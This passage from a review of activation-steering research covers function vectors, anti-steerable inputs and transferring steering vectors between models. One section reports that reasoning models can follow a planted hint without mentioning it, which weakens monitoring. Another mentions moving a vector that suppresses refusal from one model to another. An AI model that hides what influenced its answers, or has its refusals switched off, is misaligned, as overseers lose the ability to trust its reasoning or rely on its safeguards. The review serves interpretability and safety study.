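Real examples raise the positive review's score and lower the negative review's score, with an average change of +1. Adding that average to both scores makes the negative review's score positive, so it is misclassified. A linear correction fitted to the same two reviews adds five times each original score, which keeps both classifications correct.

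At the last layer, a fixed vector can only shift the label scores by the same amount every time. Kwon and colleagues also restrict the model's choices to the possible labels, which removes the easy gain that Horiba and colleagues found at that layer.

The experiment is therefore a harsh test of a constant vector, and its result does not carry over to the middle layers. The function vector and the task vector in the table are also constant, yet both improved accuracy, presumably because later layers combined them with the query. Accuracy was still 12 to 16 points lower than with real examples.

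The better corrections take longer to build. Fitting the linear function took about 43 seconds, compared with 28 for the task vector and 199 for the function vector. The 16-layer network scored 4 points higher than the linear function but took about 5.5 times as long. Each of these is built only once, and each later query took 0.023 seconds with the linear function, compared with 0.224 with the examples in the prompt.

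Kwon and colleagues also compared the linear function with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. They trained this addition to reproduce the same final states. With 10 examples, the linear function was faster to build and more accurate. With 30 or 50, LoRA was more accurate but took about three times as long.

Kwon and colleagues compared vectors without labelled answers by using KL divergence to measure how far each method's label probabilities were from those the model gives with real examples. The average distance was 0.694 for the constant vector, 0.147 for the linear function and 0.132 for the two-layer network. Across four existing methods, a smaller distance usually went with higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. The distance also reflects differences in certainty that accuracy misses, since a vector can give the right label while leaving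 the model much more or less certain than the examples would.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* and work on fine-tuned function vectors showed that a fixed vector trained by gradient descent can also do better than a plain average. The tasks differ from Kwon and colleagues' datasets, but the results suggest that part of the shortfall comes from averaging and the choice of layer, not from using the same vector for every query.

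### From word tasks to behaviours

Researchers also build averaged vectors for broad behaviours, such as writing politely or agreeing with the user. An early comparison suggested that these need a different method. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors. The in-context vector method, by Liu and colleagues, derives a direction from differences between contrasting examples and adds it at every layer.

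In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, function vectors did better than in-context vectors on antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capital cities, but worse at making toxic sentences harmless and continuing negative sentences in a positive tone. On the continuation task, function vectors even pushed the model away from the positive tone. In-context vectors were less predictable, though. Their effect depended heavily on which examples had produced them, and at high strengths the text became repetitive.

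Brumley and colleagues suggest that no small group of heads controls a broad behaviour. In their tests, function vectors worked best on tasks where the top 20 heads had large causal effects, and those effects were small for the behavioural tasks. But the comparison favoured in-context vectors, because they tuned the strength and number of examples for those vectors and kept function vectors at a fixed strength. The poor result for function vectors also came partly from settings that suit word tasks. Moving the function vector from a third of the way through the model to a middle layer raised its average score on behaviours by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised the score by up to 21%.

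### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector for a behaviour can work on average and backfire on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's views and personality. Each question has two answers, and one of them, y⁺, matches the target behaviour. The model's preference for that answer is

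m(x) = score of y⁺ − score of y⁻

An input is anti-steerable if adding the vector lowers m(x), moving the model towards the opposite behaviour. Suppose steering raises m(x) by 1 on 70 questions and lowers it by 0.5 on another 30. The average change is +0.55, which looks like success, but 30% of the questions are anti-steerable. Nadaf reports a low rate of harmful averages but acknowledges that many inputs could still be anti-steerable.

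Braun used the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 250 training questions, Braun recorded the state at layer 13 once with the matching answer appended and once with the opposite answer, and took the difference. The steering vector is the mean of these differences. Braun then measured the vector's effect on 500 other questions from the same set and looked for properties of the training states that predicted this effect.

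One such property is how well the separate differences agree in direction. Braun measured this as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the vector, which is their mean. Suppose three questions give the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), all of length 1. Their mean is (0.4, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with each of the first two and −0.45 with the third, so adding it moves the third question's activation partly away from the target. The average similarity is 0.45.

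The other property is how far apart the two groups of states lie along the steering direction. Braun projected all the states onto that direction and calculated

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻) / 2)

If the two means are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. If each standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1. With normal distributions, about 2% of each group would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint in the first case and about 31% in the second.

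Across the 36 sets, both measures predicted a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs, with statistically significant correlations. Both can be calculated before any steering, so a researcher could use them to identify vectors that are likely to be unreliable. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly describes how the model represents the behaviour.

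The link with average effect may be partly due to the vector's length. When differences disagree, they cancel, and the mean is shorter. For differences of length 1, the length of the mean equals the average cosine similarity, as the example shows (√(0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45). Braun adds the vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement also get a weaker push. This explains less about the anti-steerable inputs, since a weaker push in a good direction should still have the right sign. The two predictors also correlate with each other, and the evidence comes from one model.

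Collecting more data would not fix an inconsistent behaviour, because most of the vectors were already stable at 150 training pairs, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a vector from 500 pairs. A stable average can still fit many of the questions used to compute it poorly. Changing the prompts that produced the training states gave vectors with different directions but similar reliability.

### Steering reasoning models to mention a hint

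In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. A model may follow the hint without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which matters for monitoring AI systems. They tested a vector equal to the mean state over reasoning that mentioned the hint minus the mean over reasoning that did not, adding it at every token the model generated.

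Only the largest of three models, Gemma 3 12B, responded reliably. Its share of answers that mentioned the professor hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles), and 6 on GPQA (hard science questions). Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B changed little overall.

Changes in opposite directions offset each other in these net figures. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA with each of the four hints.

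| Hint | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| Hidden metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| A way to cheat the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| An unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |

Disturbing a long piece of reasoning early on can change what comes later, so some traces would probably switch in each direction even with a meaningless vector. Only the excess of gains over losses is evidence of steering. With about 137 questions per hint, the standard error of the net change is around 5 points, so of the four hints, only the insider tip has a clear effect.

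On MMLU, mentions of the hint rose from 62% to 89%, while the share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%. This suggests that the vector did not work by drawing the model's attention to the hint, which would have made it follow the hint more often. Among the matching answers, the share that did not mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. A single language model made all these judgements, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ratings.

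Four kinds of vector worked about equally well: averages over written templates, averages over the model's own reasoning, and two kinds trained by gradient descent. On MMLU, all four raised mentions in Gemma 3 12B by 24 to 28 points. Training therefore gave no advantage over averaging here, unlike in the experiments on word tasks.

Where steering worked at all, a vector from another hint or dataset also usually did about as well as one built for that setting. A transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with how well the receiving setting responded to its own vector (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but barely with how well the transferred vector worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Sampling noise inflates the first two correlations because both measurements use the same test questions. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this shared noise by using separate halves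 of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. They attribute the remaining gap from a perfect correlation to noise in the half-sized samples.

Nadaf found the opposite for different wordings of a word task, where transfer depended largely on the quality of the source vector. In the faithfulness tests, the questions and the model receiving the vector seem to limit transfer. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each combination of model, dataset and hint, using a probe that did not predict how well steering worked. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore come from the choice of layer.

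## Moving a vector from one model to another

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors in several models, and Da Silva and colleagues later tested them in 36. Both groups built new vectors from each model's own activations, so their results show how widely the method works, but not whether different models represent a task in the same way. Using a vector from one model to steer another tests this more directly.

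A researcher can't just copy a vector from one model to another. The models' states may differ in length. In Gemma 2, a state has 2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Even when the lengths match, the hundredth coordinate need not mean the same thing in both models, because one could rotate every state at some layer of a model and undo the rotation in the layers that follow without changing the model's behavior.

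### Fitting a map between two models

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same text and fit a linear map from one model's states to the other's. If h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two models' states for text x, the researcher chooses a matrix M and an offset b to minimise

Σ_x ‖M h_A(x) + b − h_B(x)‖² + λ‖M‖²

The second term, which some studies leave out, discourages large entries in M. For the two Gemma models, M has about 8.3 million entries, so fitting it takes a lot of text or a strong penalty. The text does not have to involve the behaviour that the vector controls.

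The offset should drop out when the vector is a difference between two states:

(M h_1 + b) − (M h_0 + b) = M (h_1 − h_0)

Suppose each state is a single number and the fitted map is h_B = 2h_A + 10. States of 3 and 4 in model A correspond to 16 and 18 in model B, so a difference of 1 becomes 2. Adding the offset to the mapped difference would wrongly give 12. With real vectors, a large offset would also make every mapped vector point in much the same direction, whatever behaviour it came from. A function vector should also be mapped without the offset, because the researcher adds it to a state. A raw layer average is a state, so it needs the offset if it is to replace a state in the other model.

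### Behaviours and response languages

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without using any activations. They took the output embeddings of 100,000 tokens, the vectors a model uses to turn its final state into token scores, and found the matrix that best mapped one model's embeddings onto the other's. They expected this to work in middle layers because a vector added to the residual stream can persist to the end, where the model applies the output embeddings.

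They moved vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, changing the steering strength affected the probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour in much the same way as it did with the larger model's own vector. They also moved vectors for toxic language between four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted them while the models continued 1,199 prompts. The moved vectors usually reduced toxicity about as much as the models' own.

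*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) fitted its maps to activations instead, using ten million tokens of text for the base models. The researchers built a refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B from 128 ordinary and 128 harmful requests, and found that it affected the 9-billion-parameter model's refusals in the same way as that model's own vector. But each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so its standard error could be as high as 13 percentage points, and the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

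They also compared the two vectors on multiple-choice questions about an assistant's views and behaviour. For most sets of questions, the model's preferences when steered with the moved vector correlated strongly with its preferences when steered with its own. But a model favours some answers over others even without steering, so the correlation could be high even if both vectors had little effect. Comparing the model steered with its own vector to the unsteered model would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions themselves.

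Bello and colleagues also add the offset to the mapped difference vector, although by the algebra above they should not. Steering with the offset alone would show whether it contributed to their results. They note that Oozeer and colleagues, working independently at the same time, had mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, omitted the offset when mapping vectors. They trained two maps together, one in each direction, with a penalty when the maps failed to undo each other. They first tested the maps by stitching, which means running one model's early layers, mapping the resulting state, and running the other model's later layers on it. Stitching from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a next-token prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller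 model alone and 2.36 for the larger one. The mapped states were therefore usable, but the mapping lost some information.

Chen and colleagues tested steering vectors meant to make a model answer in another language, using 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. Each vector was the difference between mean activations on text in that language and on English text, computed from 100 paired examples. The transferred vectors worked on average across languages, but for some languages they did about as well as the receiving model's own vectors, and for others they did almost nothing. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following instructions about answer format transferred less well.

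All these successes involve models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Results across families vary more. In one set of tests in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a vector that suppresses refusal worked much better when moved from one Llama model to another than from Llama to Qwen. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) successfully moved a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen, using a dictionary of features learned from both models instead of a fitted linear map.

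In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal moved concept vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. At the best strength, moved vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the moved vectors was not statistically significant. Native vectors barely beat the baseline either, so this was a weak test of whether transfer worked.

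### Different rules for detecting and steering

A direction in a model's activations can be added to a state to steer the model, or its dot product with a state can be used as a score to detect a concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well these two uses transfer between models. Each use requires a different rule for mapping the direction from one model to the other.

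A steering vector δ goes through the forward map, from model A to model B. For a probe w, the researcher starts with a state in B and needs to know what score A would have given it. The reverse map estimates the matching state in A, and rearranging the score gives the rule for the probe:

δ_B = M_(A→B) δ

w_B = (M_(B→A))ᵀ w

Suppose model B stores the first coordinate at twice the scale of model A and leaves the second unchanged. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, but a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). In A, applying the probe to the state (3, 4) gives 7. That state becomes (6, 4) in B, where the correctly mapped probe still gives 0.5 × 6 + 4 = 7, while a probe mapped like a steering vector would give 2 × 6 + 4 = 16.

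Sadeghi and Becker tested instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every ordered pair of models. They also moved directions for "unknown", which mark questions that a model cannot answer. The steering vectors were differences in means. For each comparison, they set the strength so that the vectors changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This prevents a vector from doing better just because it was applied more strongly.

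| Concept | Moved probe, share of native performance | Moved steering vector, share of native effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The probe figures count only performance above chance. For example, if the native probe ranks a pair of examples correctly 97% of the time and the moved one 90%, the moved probe keeps 40 of the 47 points above chance, or 85%.

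For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to treat 80% as strong transfer and anything below 50% as weak, and by those rules nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. Part of the gap also comes from the scale, because the native probes score close to perfect. On d′, the measure of separation that Braun used, moved probes keep only 65–79%, but they still keep more than the steering vector in nine cases.

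The map may cause some of the loss in steering. It explained 48–70% of the variation in states on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. It was also fitted to only about three texts for each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama's states.

Random directions provide a baseline for judging the weakest results. Steering towards "unknown" should make a model decline questions it would otherwise answer uncertainly and wrongly. Each model's own vector raised the rate of such refusals by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while a random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Random directions therefore had 6% to 30% of the effect of the model's own vector. The weakest moved vectors had 30% of that effect, so they may have done little better than chance.

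### Steering with a rotation

If two models differ only by a rotation, the probe and steering rules give the same vector. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how close models come to this, using vectors for single words. They did not average activations over examples. Instead, they measured how small changes at one layer affect the final state, averaged this sensitivity over many texts to get a matrix J, and defined the vector for word t as

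v_t = Jᵀ u_t

where u_t is the word's output vector. To first order, v_t is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text.

They then subtracted each model's average word vector and looked for a rotation R that minimises Σ_t ‖R v_t(A) − v_t(B)‖². R may turn or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. If the two models' states have different numbers of dimensions, R does this only within a part of the space that the models share. They fitted R on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

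Adding a vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely but have little effect on "carburettor". Murphy and Brostow therefore measured how the moved vector changed the scores of 2,499 other words, and correlated these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own vector.

| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
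| Linear map between output embeddings | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The paper's headline figure, that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering, is the ratio of the first two rows. It does not mean that the moved vectors had 92% of the native effect, because correlation does not measure the size of the changes. The mismatched-word control is convincing because it shows that the transfer depends on pairing the right words.

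The third row is relevant to the method of Lee and colleagues. A map between output embeddings did worst 20–33% of the way through the model, which is about where researchers usually insert function vectors. It scored 0.44–0.48 there, compared with 0.85–0.86 for the vectors built from J. The comparison with their method is not exact, because this test moved output embeddings, whereas Lee and colleagues moved vectors from middle layers.

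A rotation also moved word vectors into models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's activations for one half of a picture of two dogs. In tests of this kind, the model named the new object in that half 92% of the time, compared with 100% for its own vectors, 0.05% without steering and 0% for a shuffled map. Transfer was weaker with image classifiers trained without text, where moved vectors had about a fifth of the effect of native ones.

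### When a close match is not enough

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether one model's working state on a question could help another model answer it. They mapped states from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M and tested the larger model on 396 questions that need several steps of reasoning. The mapped states, scaled to length 1, had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own states.

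| Change to the larger model's states | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own states put back | 8.8% |
| Mapped states added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Replaced with mapped states | 0.3% |
| Replaced with mapped states of the right length | 0.8% |
| Replaced with random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |

Putting the model's own states back changed nothing, so the procedure itself did no damage. The small gain from adding mapped states is within the margin of error. Correcting the length of the mapped states barely helped when they replaced the model's own, which suggests that the remaining errors in direction were enough to break the computation.

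Transfer had little chance to help in this experiment because the larger model had already processed the whole question, and the smaller model probably had no useful information to add. The results are also more relevant to replacing states than to adding vectors to them. They do show that cosine similarity between mapped and real states poorly predicts whether the receiving model can use the mapped states.

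### Input-output tasks

The table shows what each of the main studies moved.

| Study | Content of the vector | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Behaviours, toxic language | Llama 3, GPT-2 |
| Bello and colleagues | Behaviours, mainly refusal | Gemma 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Response language, answer format | Gemma 2 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness, sentiment, "unknown" | Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 |
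| Murphy and Brostow | Single words | Five language-model families, image models |
| Zhang and Xin | States from single questions | Pythia |

None of these is an input-output task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. No published experiment appears to have moved a function vector for such a task from one model to another.

The closest test comes from Kwon and colleagues, who extended their linear correction, which varies with the query, to work across models. They applied corrections from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version on eight classification datasets. The smaller model averaged 80.0% accuracy with these corrections, compared with 73.6% with its own corrections and 80.6% with real examples.

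The gains were largest on tasks where the larger model was much better at learning from examples, such as telling subjective from objective sentences, where accuracy rose by 24 points. Accuracy fell by 13 points on classifying questions by type, where the larger model was worse. This suggests that the corrections carry over the larger model's answers, including its mistakes. The corrections act on the scores of output words, and the two models share a tokenizer, so the test avoids the problem of matching middle layers. The test is therefore closer to having the small model imitate the large one than to moving an averaged activation.

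Moving a function vector could be harder than moving a vector for a behaviour, because function vectors depend on processing in later layers. Two models might represent "antonym" along matching directions but process them differently in those layers. A map fitted on ordinary text might also miss directions that matter mainly at the end of a list of word pairs. A useful test would compare the moved vector with the receiving model's own vector, a random direction, and a moved vector for another task with the same kind of answer.

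### Function vectors in models that process images

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* extends the method to models that take images, but builds the vectors separately in each model. Its artificial images contain six objects: one near the centre, one on each of that object's four sides, and a distractor. The model sees four example images that share a relation, such as "above", and must then name the object in that relation to the central one in a new image. For each relation, the researchers used the ten heads with the largest average indirect effects. Their corrupted prompts had four examples that each showed a different relation, instead of shuffled labels.

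The table gives accuracy on images of objects that had not appeared in the images used to build the vectors.

| Model | Real examples | Averaged function vector | Fine-tuned function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

Guessing at random among the other five objects would be right 20% of the time, so the averaged vectors are weak evidence that either model represents the relation. The fine-tuned vector in Qwen3-VL clearly selects the right object, but training may have added information that the average lacked.

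The relation vectors could also be combined. For a new relation such as "above left", the researchers took one example pair and measured the probability of the right answer with each of the four basic vectors. They used these probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, as weights in a sum of the vectors. On new images, the combined vector scored 45.1% in Qwen3-VL and 16.8% in OpenFlamingo, compared with 28.7% and 8.1% for four real examples.

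### Which models the tests cover

Most of the transfer experiments use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest models are versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, and the largest is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The experiments cover the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. *VERS* (2026) also maps steering vectors between reasoning models, including some with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters.

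All of these models have open weights. None of the studies moved a vector into or out of a frontier model. Doing so would require access to internal activations, which developers of closed models do not normally give outsiders. The word-vector technique that Murphy and Brostow use comes from work on Anthropic's Claude models, but that work studied each model separately.
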